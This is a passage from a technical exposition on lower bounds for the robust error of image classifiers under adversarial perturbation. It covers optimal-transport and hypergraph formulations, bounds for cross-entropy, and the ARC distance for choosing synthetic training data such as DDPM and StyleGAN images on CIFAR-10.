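Widespread labelling errors are more serious. A cat mislabelled as a horse may be very close to correctly labelled cats, so the matching counts an error that would disappear if we corrected the label. The matched images are worth inspecting when the bound is small but positive.

### The effect of the norm

The choice of norm can determine whether the bound is informative. Under the ℓ∞ norm, two images of handwritten digits are almost as far apart as possible if one has a white stroke where the other has black background. Yang and colleagues measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between training images of different classes, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The bound is zero when ε is less than half this distance.

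| Data set | Usual budget | Smallest distance between classes | Bound is zero for ε below |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.368 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

The bound stays at zero until the budget reaches about 1.5 times its usual value on SVHN, and between 3.4 and 18 times that value on the other three data sets.

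Bhagoji and colleagues computed the ℓ∞ bound for two classes from MNIST and two from Fashion-MNIST. The bound was almost always zero for ε below 0.5. It jumped to 50% at ε = 0.5 because the attacker can then turn every image into the same uniform grey.

The Euclidean (ℓ2) norm adds up differences over all pixels, so the bound rises more gradually, but it is also zero at small budgets. Dai, Ding and colleagues measured the Euclidean distance from each CIFAR-10 image to the nearest image of another class in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification* (2023). The averages for the ten classes range from 8.2 to 10.9, while a common attack budget is 0.5.

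### The 2019 image experiments

Bhagoji and colleagues first compared the bound with trained networks in 2019. They used classes 3 and 7 of three image collections: the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST, dresses and sneakers in Fashion-MNIST, and cats and horses in CIFAR-10. They computed the bound for a Euclidean attacker using 2,000 training images from each class.

They then trained networks on attacked images, using a three-layer convolutional network for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. Without an attack, the three-layer network was 99.9% accurate and the ResNet-18 was 97% accurate. To measure robust error, they attacked the same images with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes an image to increase the network's loss while keeping the change within the budget.

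The networks' robust error was above the bound on all three data sets. The gap widened as the budget grew and was largest on CIFAR-10. Training did not converge at budgets above 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10.

Bhagoji and colleagues suggest that training fails because, at these budgets, many attacked images lie close to the boundary between the classes. This is plausible for MNIST. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues repeated the calculation with 5,000 images per class in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021). They found that the optimum on MNIST rises above zero at a budget of about 3.0, so some digits are already indistinguishable at 3.8. On CIFAR-10, the optimum stays at zero until about 4.0. Some classifier therefore still gets every training image right under attack at 1.5, and the attacked images lie close only to the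 network's own boundary. The networks performed much worse on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, even though CIFAR-10 is the easier of the two by the bound.

### Comparisons with later classifiers

Large gaps also appear in later work. Dai and colleagues compared a multi-class version of the bound with the best certified models on a 2023 leaderboard. A certified model comes with a proof, for each image it counts as robust, that no attack within the budget changes its answer. On MNIST, the bound is zero at budgets of 1.52 and 2.0, while the best models had errors of 27% and 44%. On CIFAR-10, the bound is also zero at budgets of 1.0 and 2.0, while the best models had errors of 60% and 80%.

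It is therefore also zero on CIFAR-10 at the smaller budget of 0.5. In 2026 experiments by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, the most robust ResNet-18 still had a robust error of about 42% at that budget.

### What a gap can mean

We can split the gap between a network's robust error on test data and the bound for its training data into three parts:

test error − bound = (test error − training error) + (training error − lowest training error this network could reach) + (lowest training error this network could reach − bound).

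All errors here are measured under attack. The first part reflects how well the network generalizes, the second how well the optimizer did, and the third the limits of the model family. The bound gives only their total. Measuring the training error isolates the first part, but the other two are hard to separate because we rarely know the lowest error a network could reach.

In one of the 2021 experiments, the whole gap came from generalization. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 1.0 reached a training loss of zero under attack, matching the bound, but its robust accuracy on test images was just above 50%. More training data might help. The bound may also be too optimistic, because a finite sample can miss conflicts between classes that exist in the full distribution. In that case, some of the test error would remain however much data we collected.

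Test images give a partial check on how common conflicts are outside the training set. Yang and colleagues found that, in the four data sets in the table above, test images were also more than 2ε from every training image of another class at the usual ℓ∞ budgets. Such conflicts therefore seem to be rare at those budgets, but this result doesn't show whether they are rare at larger ones.

In other experiments, the network fails even on its training data. Dai and colleagues trained a large network on 1,000 images each of planes, birds and ships from CIFAR-10. At a budget where the optimal robust error is close to zero, the network's robust error on these images was about 60% at best, and guessing would give 67%. Larger networks helped only at the smallest budget tested, 1.0. This suggests that the optimizer is the problem, but the model family could also be, since a different kind of network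 might do better. Yang and colleagues constructed networks that are both accurate and robust on some image data sets, so for those data the difficulty is in finding the right weights.

Training does not always improve when we remove the images that no classifier can reliably get right. Deleting a vertex cover helped nearest-neighbour classifiers, but a similar step did not help Dai and colleagues' network. At a budget of 3, its robust error over all the training images was 64% when they left out the hard images and 57% when they kept them. Training also minimizes cross-entropy instead of the error rate, which may contribute to the gap between the network and the optimum. The choice of loss cannot be the only cause, because the 2021 experiments showed a gap even when both were measured in cross-entropy. Kim and Kwon wrote in 2026 that a quantitative understanding of how adversarially trained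 classifiers behave statistically was still incomplete.

The network's measured error can also be wrong. An attack may miss some errors, which makes the gap look too small. A certified error counts every image for which the proof fails, so it can make the gap look too large. In the 2021 experiments, a ResNet-50 trained on Fashion-MNIST had a cross-entropy of 0.387 under attack on its training data, below the computed optimum of 0.401. No classifier can go below the optimum on the same data, so the attack most likely missed some of the worst perturbations.

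## Handling more than two classes and other loss functions

With two classes, a maximum matching gives the optimal robust error, but this fails with three. Suppose a cat, a dog and a fox, all equally likely, lie at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1, and the attacker can move each up to 0.55 in Euclidean distance. The attacker can move any two of them to the same point, since the midpoint of each side is only 0.5 from its ends. But it can't move all three to the same point, because the centre of the triangle is 1/√3 ≈ 0.577 from each corner and every other point is further than that from at least one corner.

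Any two of the three pairs share an input, so a matching can use only one pair. This gives a lower bound of 1/3 on the robust error, but no classifier achieves an error that low.

### Hard and soft classifiers

A hard classifier gives each point a single label, so its label at the midpoint between the cat and the dog is wrong for at least one of them. The same holds for the other two pairs, and the classifier can therefore withstand attacks on at most one of the three inputs. Labeling everything "cat" achieves this, and the lowest robust error of a hard classifier is thus 2/3.

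A soft classifier returns a probability for each label. Its error on an attacked input is the probability it gives to wrong labels. Let q be the lowest probability of the right label to which the attacker can reduce an input. The probabilities of "cat" and "dog" at their midpoint add up to at most 1, so

q_cat + q_dog ≤ 1, q_dog + q_fox ≤ 1, q_cat + q_fox ≤ 1.

Adding these gives q_cat + q_dog + q_fox ≤ 3/2, so the mean of q is at most 1/2 and the robust error is at least 1/2. A classifier can reach this bound by assigning probability 1/2 to each of the two possible labels at points the attacker can reach from two of the inputs, and probability 1 to the only possible label at points the attacker can reach from just one.

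The attacker can also guarantee an error of 1/2 without knowing the classifier by moving half of each corner's mass to each of the two nearest midpoints. Every midpoint then has two equally likely labels.

Dai and colleagues point out that a soft classifier is equivalent to a hard one that draws its label at random. The error of 1/2 holds only if the attacker cannot predict the draw. A program that always returns the most probable label is a hard classifier, and its error is at least 2/3. With two classes, some hard classifier always does as well as the best soft one.

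At a budget of 0.58, the attacker can bring all three inputs to the centre. The probabilities that a soft classifier assigns to the three classes there add up to at most 1, so its lowest possible error rises to 2/3. The attacker can make the same pairs of inputs indistinguishable at 0.55 and 0.58, so a method that uses only pairs cannot detect this change. Kim and Kwon illustrate how an arbitrarily small shift of one input can remove a three-way overlap.

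If the three inputs have unequal shares, the best robust accuracy at 0.58 is the largest share. At 0.55 it is the larger of that share and 1/2. The three-way overlap therefore matters only if every class has less than half of the data.

### The attacker's problem with many classes

*The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification* (García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim, 2022) extends the two-class theory to any number of classes. Let D_i be the part of the data distribution with label i, so its total mass is the share of the data with that label. The attacker moves each D_i to some D_i′ without changing labels and incurs a transport cost, cost(D_i, D_i′). As before, this cost is either 0 or infinite for a fixed budget.

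Once the attacker has chosen the D_i′, the best classifier gives each point the label with the most mass there. The mass it classifies correctly equals the total mass of the smallest measure λ that is at least as large as every D_i′ everywhere. The attacker wants the classes to overlap as much as possible, which makes λ small, and so solves

B = inf { λ(X) + Σ cost(D_i, D_i′) : λ ≥ D_i′ for every i },

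where λ(X) is the total mass of λ. García Trillos and colleagues prove that the attacker loses nothing by moving first, so the optimal value of the original game is 1 − B. For a fixed budget this value is the optimal robust error. The proof requires closed balls to be compact in that case, as they are in Euclidean space.

They call this a generalized barycenter problem. An ordinary Wasserstein barycenter is a probability distribution with the lowest total transport cost to several given distributions. Here λ only has to cover the moved classes, and its mass is not fixed. In the triangle at budget 0.55, each midpoint receives mass 1/6 from each of two classes. A measure λ with mass 1/6 at each of the three midpoints covers all three moved classes, so B = 1/2.

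The same problem has a multimarginal form, in which a transport plan joins inputs from several classes at once. For each non-empty set A of labels, let π_A distribute mass over groups x_A that contain one input from each class in A. Let c_A(x_A) be the lowest total cost of bringing the group to one point. For a fixed budget, it is 0 if some point lies within ε of every input in the group and infinite otherwise. Then

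B = min Σ_A ∫ (1 + c_A) dπ_A,

where the mass that the groups use from each class i must add up to D_i. The 1 in the cost counts each unit of group mass once, however many inputs the group contains, because a classifier can be right about only one of them. Groups with a single input represent inputs that the attacker leaves alone. With two classes, this is the partial transport problem again, with B equal to 1 minus the mass of the indistinguishable pairs.

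### Reading a robust classifier off the dual

The dual problem assigns a number g_i(x) to each input x of each class i:

B is the supremum of Σ_i ∫ g_i dD_i over functions g_i that satisfy Σ_{i in A} g_i(x_i) ≤ 1 + c_A(x_A) for every set A and every group x_A.

We can interpret g_i(x) as the probability that the classifier is guaranteed to give the right label for x under attack. For a fixed budget, the constraint requires these probabilities to sum to at most 1 over any group of points that the attacker can move to a common point. In the triangle at budget 0.55, all three probabilities are 1/2.

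For a finite data set, the classifier gives each label i a probability of at least f_i(z) at any point z, where f_i(z) is the largest g_i among the class-i inputs within ε of z, or 0 if there are none. The attacker can move all the inputs that supply these values to z, so the values add up to at most 1, and any remaining probability can go to an arbitrary label. If the attacker moves a class-i input x to z, then x is within ε of z, so f_i(z) is at least g_i(x). The classifier therefore provides the guarantee for every input at once.

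For a general cost c, García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, write the rule as

f_i(z) = max { 0, sup_x [ g_i(x) − c(x, z) ] },

where x ranges over the inputs of class i. They note that for continuous distributions and a fixed budget, it takes extra care to show that this function is measurable.

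### The hypergraph program

Dai and colleagues reached the same dual independently for finite data sets. They represent the data as a conflict hypergraph, which is a graph whose edges can join more than two points. Each edge is a mergeable group, a set of inputs with different labels that the attacker can move to one common point. If input v has probability p_v, the optimal robust accuracy is the solution of a linear program:

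maximize Σ p_v·q_v, subject to q_v ≥ 0 and Σ_{v in e} q_v ≤ 1 for every mergeable group e.

For hard classifiers, every q_v must be 0 or 1. The problem is then to find a set of inputs with the largest total weight such that no two conflict. This is NP-hard in general when there are more than two classes.

The first task is to find the mergeable groups. With Euclidean distance, a group is mergeable if the smallest ball that contains it has radius at most ε. Dai and colleagues compute the radius r of the sphere through all the inputs from D, here the matrix of squared distances between them:

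r² = 1 / (2·1ᵀD⁻¹1), where 1 is a vector of ones.

For the triangle, this gives r² = 1/3, as before. The formula gives the smallest ball when the centre of the sphere lies in the convex hull of the inputs. Otherwise, a subset of the inputs determines the ball.

The ℓ∞ norm is easier to handle because the points within reach of each input form a box. Boxes that overlap in pairs always share a point, so three inputs that conflict in pairs are always mergeable, and an example like the triangle at budget 0.55 cannot occur under this norm.

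The main difficulty is the number of groups. With ten classes of 100 inputs each, there are more than 10²⁰ possible groups, and at large budgets many of them are mergeable.

### Leaving out the larger groups

We can shorten the program by including only the constraints for groups of at most m inputs. Removing the other constraints can only raise the maximum robust accuracy and lower the computed error, so the result is still a valid lower bound. Dai and colleagues interpret it as the optimal error in an easier game, where the classifier receives a list of m labels that includes the right one.

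Setting every q_v to 1/m satisfies all the remaining constraints, so such a bound can never exceed 1 − 1/m. With pairs alone (m = 2), the bound is at most 50%, even if the attacker can move inputs from ten equally common classes to the same point and the true optimal error is 90%.

*An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* bounds the error from this truncation. If the optimal full plan puts mass M_k into groups of k inputs, the truncated bound is too low by at most the sum of (k/m − 1)·M_k over all k greater than m. The proof spreads the mass of each large group evenly over its subsets of size m, which multiplies that mass by k/m. In the triangle at budget 0.58, the optimal plan puts mass 1/3 into one group of three. With m = 2, the error is therefore at most (3/2 − 1)·1/3 = 1/6, which is exactly the difference between the full bound of 2/3 and the truncated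 bound of 1/2.

Truncation does not change the optimal value if the program for pairs has an optimal solution in which every q_v is 0 or 1. The pair constraints then allow at most one input in any mergeable group to have the value 1, so the solution also satisfies the constraints for all larger groups.

This may explain why larger groups made so little difference in the experiments of Dai and colleagues, who used a Euclidean attacker on the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 3, they found 3 million mergeable groups of three and 10 million groups of four, but including them did not change the bound. In three-class problems, groups of three raised the bound only when the optimal robust error was above about 40%. For the MNIST digits 1, 4 and 7, that error was 0.45% at ε = 2, 11.0% at ε = 3 and 25.9% at ε = 3.5.

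Another bound, which looks faster to compute, combines the optimal errors of all the two-class problems. It is weaker because the attacker must use only the input's label to choose which other class to imitate. Suppose half of the cats conflict with half of the dogs, the other dogs with half of the foxes, and the other foxes with the other cats. If each conflict is one-to-one, the optimal error is 50%, because every input is in a conflict. But only half of the inputs in each two-class problem conflict, so each problem has an optimal error of 25%, and combining them also gives 25%. Dai and colleagues found this bound much looser than the one from pairs of inputs.

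They also computed an upper bound on the optimum by constructing a hard classifier at random. The procedure draws inputs repeatedly and keeps each one that appears before all the inputs it conflicts with. No two of the kept inputs conflict, so a hard classifier can classify them all correctly, and a generalization of the Caro–Wei theorem from graph theory gives their expected total probability. The upper bound was close to the lower bounds at small budgets, but rose sharply starting at a budget of 3.0 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10.

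The running times for CIFAR-10 at ε = 4 show how much the larger groups cost.

| Method | Type of bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of up to 2 inputs | Lower | 188 seconds |
| Groups of up to 3 inputs | Lower | 2.9 hours |
| Groups of up to 4 inputs | Lower | More than a day |
| Combined two-class problems, run in sequence | Lower | 328 seconds |
| Random hard classifier | Upper | 192 seconds |

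### Faster solvers

*An Optimal Transport Approach* compares linear programming with a version of the Sinkhorn algorithm, which adds a small reward, with weight η, for spreading mass over many groups. With this reward, the best plan has a simple form with one adjustable factor per input. The algorithm corrects the factors of one class at a time until the plan uses the right amount of mass from every input. A final rounding step removes any remaining mismatch, which makes the plan feasible and therefore gives a valid lower bound on the error.

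With groups of up to m inputs, the worst-case work for n inputs per class grows roughly like nᵐ, instead of like n to the power of the number of classes. The computed errors were somewhat below those from linear programming, but the algorithm could handle budgets at which the linear program took too long. A smaller η brings the two sets of errors closer together, though values below about 0.01 cause numerical problems.

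With 100 images from each of the ten classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10, groups of up to two and up to three inputs gave nearly identical bounds whenever the error was below 30%. In smaller problems with four classes of 50 images, the bound from pairs also matched the exact optimum in almost every case up to 30% error. The differences grew above 30%, especially under the ℓ∞ norm. This fits the geometry of that norm, under which any three inputs that conflict in pairs also form a mergeable group that the pairs-only program leaves out.

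A larger budget does not always favor larger groups. The same work describes three inputs at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1, each with a partner of another class about 2.02 away. At budgets between 0.577 and 1.010, the best attack merges the three inner inputs and leaves their partners unchanged, for an error of 2/6. Just above 1.010, the best attack merges each inner input with its partner instead, for an error of 3/6.

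*Genetic Column Generation for Computing Lower Bounds for Adversarial Classification* (Penka, 2024) avoids fixing a maximum group size. Its method relies on linear programming theory, which guarantees that some optimal plan for N inputs uses at most N groups. The method starts with each input in a separate group and solves the linear program. It then adds or exchanges inputs in the groups that the current plan uses, keeps the new groups that are mergeable, and solves the program again. Each solution gives a lower bound on the error, and the bound never gets worse, but the search can stall before it reaches the optimum.

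Penka tested the method on 1,000 points from ten overlapping normal distributions in the plane, where an exhaustive search found nearly 10 million mergeable groups at the largest budget. The genetic search ran for at most 300 seconds per budget and came within 1% of the exact values. It was equally accurate on 3,000 test images from 30 classes of CIFAR-100 for budgets up to 5.4. At 5.4, some groups had 11 images and the exhaustive search took about 45 minutes. At larger budgets the genetic search did not converge, so its bounds there may be well below the optimum.

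Penka chose these data sets because truncation should lose a lot on them. Dai and colleagues saw no effect from larger groups on CIFAR-100 at the budgets they tested. Both results can hold, because how much large groups matter depends on the budget and on how many classes overlap. At a budget of 0.5, which is common on CIFAR-10, truncation loses nothing because the exact bound is already zero.

The search converges faster when the attacker is penalized for squared distance instead of having a fixed budget. A group's coefficient in the objective is then 1 plus 1/τ² times the sum of the squared distances from its inputs to their mean, where a larger τ means a stronger attacker. Every group is now allowed, but the algorithm can use the dual solution to find the new groups that would improve the plan and discard the rest. On the CIFAR-100 images, it converged in under 400 seconds for τ up to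 7.

### Cross-entropy

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right label. A classifier with the lowest robust error can have infinite cross-entropy, because it may give the right label probability 0 on some inputs. Suppose a dog is indistinguishable from each of two cats, and all three are equally likely. The lowest robust error is 1/3, which a classifier reaches by giving the label "dog" probability 0. If it instead gives "dog" probability a and "cat" probability 1 − a, the mean cross-entropy is −(log a + 2·log(1 − a))/3, which is lowest at a = 1/3, where it is 0.637.

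Bhagoji and colleagues solved this problem for two classes in 2021. The attacker can merge the same inputs whatever the loss, so changing the loss changes the objective but not the constraints on q. Their formulation covers any loss that depends on a soft classifier's outputs, and they designed an efficient algorithm for it, which they proved correct. They also explored training networks on the optimal probabilities instead of the original labels.

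A lower bound on robust error is also a lower bound on cross-entropy, because −log q is never less than 1 − q. But it can be much too low. In the example, it gives 0.333, while the optimal cross-entropy is 0.637. Since the logarithm is concave, we can raise the bound to −log(1 − 1/3) = 0.405 without solving another program, but this is still far below the optimum. If one dog conflicts with 99 cats, the optimal robust error is 0.01 and the optimal cross-entropy is 0.056. On data with no conflicts, both optima are zero, so changing the loss cannot make the bound informative at small budgets.

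### Many classes and general losses

García Trillos and García Trillos extend these results to many classes and to losses that are convex in the classifier's output. For cross-entropy and a fixed budget, their dual problem is to

minimize −Σ_i ∫ log ψ_i dD_i, subject to Σ_{i in A} ψ_i(x_i) ≤ 1 for every mergeable group.

The constraints are the same as for robust error, so truncating the groups still gives valid lower bounds. At a point z, the optimal classifier's output for label i is the largest ψ_i among the class-i inputs within ε of z, divided by the sum of these maxima over all labels.

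On the attacker's side, an entropy penalty replaces the requirement that λ cover every moved class. The optimal cross-entropy is

1 − inf { λ(X) + Σ KL(D_i′ | λ) + Σ cost(D_i, D_i′) },

where KL(D_i′ | λ) = ∫ log(dD_i′/dλ) dD_i′ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Now λ can be smaller than some D_i′, at a price. For any given attack, the best λ is the sum of the D_i′, which has mass 1. Substituting it leaves the conditional entropy of the label given the attacked input, minus the transport cost. The attacker therefore tries to make the label as uncertain as possible. In the triangle at budget 0.55, each midpoint has two equally likely labels, so the optimal cross-entropy is log 2 ≈ 0.693, compared with an optimal robust error of 0.5.

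A family of losses connects the two cases:

ℓ_α(q) = (1 − q^(1−α)) / (1 − α).

At α = 0 the loss is the error 1 − q, and as α approaches 1 it becomes cross-entropy. The corresponding penalties are Tsallis relative entropies, which generalize the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For α below 1, the optimal classifier may give some labels probability 0. The loss increases with α, so the optimal loss for a smaller α is a lower bound on the optimal loss for a larger α. The paper also derives the optimal classifier for quadratic loss, a loss that depends on the probabilities of all labels, not only the correct one.

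García Trillos and García Trillos first tested the bounds on three classes of 20 points each, drawn from normal distributions in the plane. As the budget grows, all points become confusable, and the bound rises to 2/3 for robust error and to log 3 ≈ 1.10 for cross-entropy, which is 65% higher than the cross-entropy bound taken from robust error. At ε = 1, the two optimal classifiers differed noticeably only near the boundaries between classes, where the cross-entropy classifier tended to assign more probability to a point's own label.

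The next experiment used 50 MNIST images of each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, with groups of up to two or three images. The bounds again rose with α, and including groups of three made little difference at small budgets. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the solver failed to converge for cross-entropy at large budgets, but the solution for α = 0.75 was still available and gave a higher valid bound on cross-entropy than the optimal robust error did. Starting the solver from the solution for a smaller α made it converge much faster.

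## Choosing synthetic training data by its distance from real data

Suppose we have several generative models and want the one whose images will train the most robust classifier for real data. The transfer theorem suggests picking the model with the smallest conditional Wasserstein distance from the real data, but this distance is hard to estimate from image samples. Sehwag and colleagues propose a substitute called ARC, which we can compute by training classifiers.

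A discriminator is a classifier that tells real inputs from synthetic ones. A robust discriminator does so while both are under attack. Its robust accuracy at budget ε, with real data D and synthetic data S counted equally, is

Racc_ε(σ) = ½·Pr[ σ labels every point within ε of x "real" ] + ½·Pr[ σ labels every point within ε of z "synthetic" ],

with x drawn from D and z from S. Let Racc*_ε be the highest value that any discriminator σ reaches. It is never below 50%, because a discriminator that labels everything "real" is right half the time. As the budget grows, Racc*_ε falls towards 50%, and it falls sooner if the two distributions are close. ARC is the area between this curve and the 50% line:

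ARC(D, S) = ∫ (Racc*_ε − ½) dε, over all ε from 0 to ∞.

The definition of Racc*_ε in Sehwag and colleagues' main text has a minimum over discriminators, but it should be a maximum because it refers to the best discriminator. With a minimum, Racc*_ε would be 0 at every budget, since a discriminator can get everything wrong, and ARC would be minus infinity.

### Why the distance is at least four times ARC

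We can treat "real" and "synthetic" as two equally common classes and apply the two-class theorem. It gives Racc*_ε = ½ + ½·C_ε, where C_ε is the smallest share of pairs that a plan between real and synthetic inputs must leave distinguishable. In a space with midpoints, the distinguishable pairs are those more than 2ε apart. Any plan π therefore gives an upper limit:

Racc*_ε − ½ ≤ ½·Pr[ d(x, z) > 2ε ], with (x, z) drawn from π.

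Now integrate both sides over ε and substitute t = 2ε:

ARC(D, S) ≤ ¼ ∫ Pr[ d(x, z) > t ] dt = ¼·E[ d(x, z) ].

The last step holds because the mean of a non-negative quantity is the integral of the probabilities that it exceeds t. So the mean distance of every plan is at least four times ARC. If D and S have the same label shares, one such plan draws a label and then pairs inputs by the best plan for that label. Its mean distance is the conditional Wasserstein distance, which gives

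cwd(D, S) ≥ 4·ARC(D, S).

The two sides are equal for concentric spheres. Suppose the real inputs of a single class are spread evenly over a sphere of radius r, and the synthetic ones over a sphere of radius r + w with the same centre. The transport distance between them is w, because moving every point straight outwards moves it by w, and no plan can move a point less than that. For budgets below w/2, a discriminator that splits the space at radius r + w/2 is always right. From w/2 upwards, the attacker can move both spheres onto the one halfway between them, and no discriminator does better than guessing. ARC is therefore ½·w/2 = w/4, and four times this equals the transport distance w.

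### What a small ARC can hide

A large ARC proves that a generator is far from the real data, but a generator with a small ARC can be far away too. For example, let the real inputs be equally likely at 0, 1, …, 99 and the synthetic ones at 1, 2, …, 100. The W1 distance is 1, and the average robustness of a classifier that errs at 200 and above changes by 1. But a discriminator can distinguish the two distributions only at 0 and 100. The best discriminator is right 50.5% of the time for budgets below 0.5 and 50% of the time for budgets of 0.5 or more, so four times ARC is only 0.01.

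The gap arises because the plan that determines ARC can change with the budget. At small budgets, the best plan leaves 99 points in place and moves the point at 0 to 100. At budgets of 0.5 and above, the best plan moves every point by 1. Both plans have a mean distance of 1, but ARC at each budget depends only on the plan that leaves fewer distinguishable pairs.

ARC also ignores labels. Suppose the real data has two equally common classes, with class + on a sphere of radius 1 and class − on a sphere of radius 3. If the generator swaps the labels, the unlabelled inputs have the same distribution, so ARC is 0, but the conditional Wasserstein distance is 2. This contradicts part of the published theorem, which states that equality holds whenever the real and synthetic inputs of each label form concentric spheres, but whose proof covers only one pair of spheres.

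We can account for labels by computing ARC separately for each label and averaging the results. The proof above applies within each label, so four times this average is still a lower bound on the conditional Wasserstein distance. In the example with swapped spheres, this bound gives the correct value of 2.

In practice, a trained network stands in for the best discriminator. If training fails to find a good one, the measured ARC is too low and the generator looks better than it is. A weak attack during testing makes the ARC too high, so the generator looks worse than it is.

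### Seven generators for CIFAR-10

In 2021, Sehwag and colleagues compared seven image generators. Six were generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train a generator against a discriminator. The seventh was DDPM, a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step. For each generator, they trained a ResNet-18 to resist attacks, using one million synthetic images and no real ones. They then measured each classifier's robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images against an attacker who could change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

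To compute ARC, they trained a new ResNet-18 as a discriminator at each of several budgets and tested it on 10,000 held-out synthetic images and the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They also computed the Fréchet inception distance (FID), the usual measure of image quality. FID extracts image features with an image-recognition network, fits one normal distribution to the real features and another to the synthetic ones, and computes the squared W2 distance between the two distributions. FID is therefore also a transport cost, but it compares features instead of pixels and ignores labels.

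| Generator | Source of labels | Robust accuracy on real images | FID | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | Separate classifier | 53.1% | 3.17 | 0.06 |
| StyleGAN | Generator | 45.0% | 2.92 | 0.32 |
| WGAN-ALP | Separate classifier | 43.5% | 12.96 | 1.09 |
| E2GAN | Separate classifier | 39.6% | 11.26 | 1.19 |
| DiffCrBigGAN | Generator | 33.7% | 4.30 | 1.30 |
| NDA | Generator | 33.4% | 12.61 | 1.43 |
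| DiffBigGAN | Generator | 32.4% | 4.61 | 1.55 |

ARC puts all seven generators in the right order, which a random ranking would have a 1 in 5,040 chance of doing. FID misplaces them by 1.7 ranks on average and ranks StyleGAN above DDPM. Using features from a network trained on CIFAR-10 did not fix this.

The ARC values appear to be in pixel levels out of 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, ARC could not exceed 0.25, because an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can turn every image grey. If the values are in pixel levels, DiffBigGAN's images are on average at least about 6 levels from real ones, close to the 8 levels the attacker may use. For DDPM, the lower bound is only about a quarter of a level.

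Labels may explain part of the result. The three lowest-ranked generators all supplied their own labels, as did one other. The remaining three produced unlabelled images, which Sehwag and colleagues labelled with a network that is 99.0% accurate on the CIFAR-10 test set. If the GANs often generated images of the wrong class, that would lower robust accuracy without affecting ARC. The experiment does not separate the effect of wrong labels from that of poor image quality.

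ARC also predicted accuracy less exactly for networks trained without attacks. Networks trained this way on images from WGAN-ALP and E2GAN were 92.3% and 92.7% accurate on real images, compared with 91.2% for StyleGAN, even though StyleGAN has a much lower ARC.

### Why ordinary discriminators are not enough

Without an attack, a ResNet-18 distinguished synthetic images from real ones with 98.3% accuracy for DDPM and at least 99.6% for each of the GANs. Such scores give almost no information about distance, because the best possible accuracy at budget 0 depends only on total variation. Total variation is at its maximum whenever the two distributions do not overlap, however close they are, and a faint artefact in every synthetic image is enough to prevent overlap. For DDPM, a very small attack budget made the discriminator almost useless, which suggests that it had relied on such artefacts.

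Newer generators have not changed this. In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) had four recent image generators recreate ImageNet photographs of big cats and bears from written captions. Many of the results look photorealistic, but a neural network still told them apart from the photographs almost perfectly.

Sehwag and colleagues also tried average distance to the nearest real image, which fails for a different reason. It ranged only from 8.96 to 10.10 across the seven generators and misplaced them by 2.0 ranks on average. A generator that only copied one real photograph would score zero, although its distribution would be far from the real one. A transport plan avoids this problem because it must also account for the real images that the generator misses. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) addresses the same problem by measuring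 coverage, the share of real images with at least one synthetic image nearby. The paper hypothesizes that modern text-to-image models trade variety for realism, which makes their images worse for ordinary training.

Robust discriminators can also rank individual images. Sehwag and colleagues scored each synthetic image by how synthetic it still looked to the discriminator after an attacker had made it look as real as possible. They sorted six million DDPM images into ten groups by this score and trained a network on each group together with the real training images. Robust accuracy differed by up to 4 percentage points between the groups with the lowest and highest scores. Selecting the best 10 million of 15 million images raised robust accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.5 points on average over a random selection, depending on the attacker's norm.

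### Adding synthetic images to the real ones

The largest gains in 2021 came from training on real and synthetic images together. Adding 10 million DDPM images raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-34-10, a wide residual network with 46 million parameters, from 53.1% to 60.6% on CIFAR-10. Adding StyleGAN images instead lowered it from 53.1% to 52.5%, despite their better FID. On ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, DDPM images raised robust accuracy by only 0.3 points.

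The distance between distributions cannot explain these gains by itself. A ResNet-18 reached 53.1% when trained on a million DDPM images and no real ones, but only 48.7% when trained on the 50,000 real CIFAR-10 images, even though the distance from the real distribution to itself is zero. Sehwag and colleagues split a classifier's average robustness on real data into its robustness on the training images, a loss on new images from the same source, and a further loss from moving to real data. The conditional Wasserstein distance limits only the loss from moving to real data. Synthetic data helps if having many more images reduces the loss on new images by more than the move to real data adds.

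In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of the amount of synthetic data while keeping the generator and training length fixed. They used a WRN-28-10, a network of similar design with 36 million parameters.

| Synthetic images added | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| None | 54.37% |
| 50,000 | 55.71% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% |
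| 500,000 | 62.76% |
| 1 million | 63.35% |
| 50 million | 64.53% |

Every row with synthetic data uses the same synthetic distribution, so its distance from the real data is also the same. The extra images also prevent robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack on test images falls late in training. Without synthetic data, robust accuracy fell from a peak of 54.37% to 45.29% by the end of training, but with a million synthetic images it did not fall. Quantity also mattered in an earlier experiment in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Contrastive Guided Diffusion Process* (2022), where images from a diffusion model steered towards more informative examples gave a robust accuracy of 56.18% with 50,000 images and 59.74% with a million.

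### Better diffusion models

Wang and colleagues replaced DDPM with a newer diffusion model, EDM, and left the rest of the training almost unchanged. A WRN-70-16 trained with 50 million EDM images reached 70.69%. The previous best for that network without outside data was 66.11%, with 100 million DDPM images.

They also varied image quality within EDM by changing the number of denoising steps. With a million images each, 5 steps gave an FID of 35.54 and a robust accuracy of 57.78%, 10 steps gave 2.48 and 62.81%, and 20 steps gave 1.82 and 63.35%. They concluded that generated data closer to the real data makes the classifier more robust.

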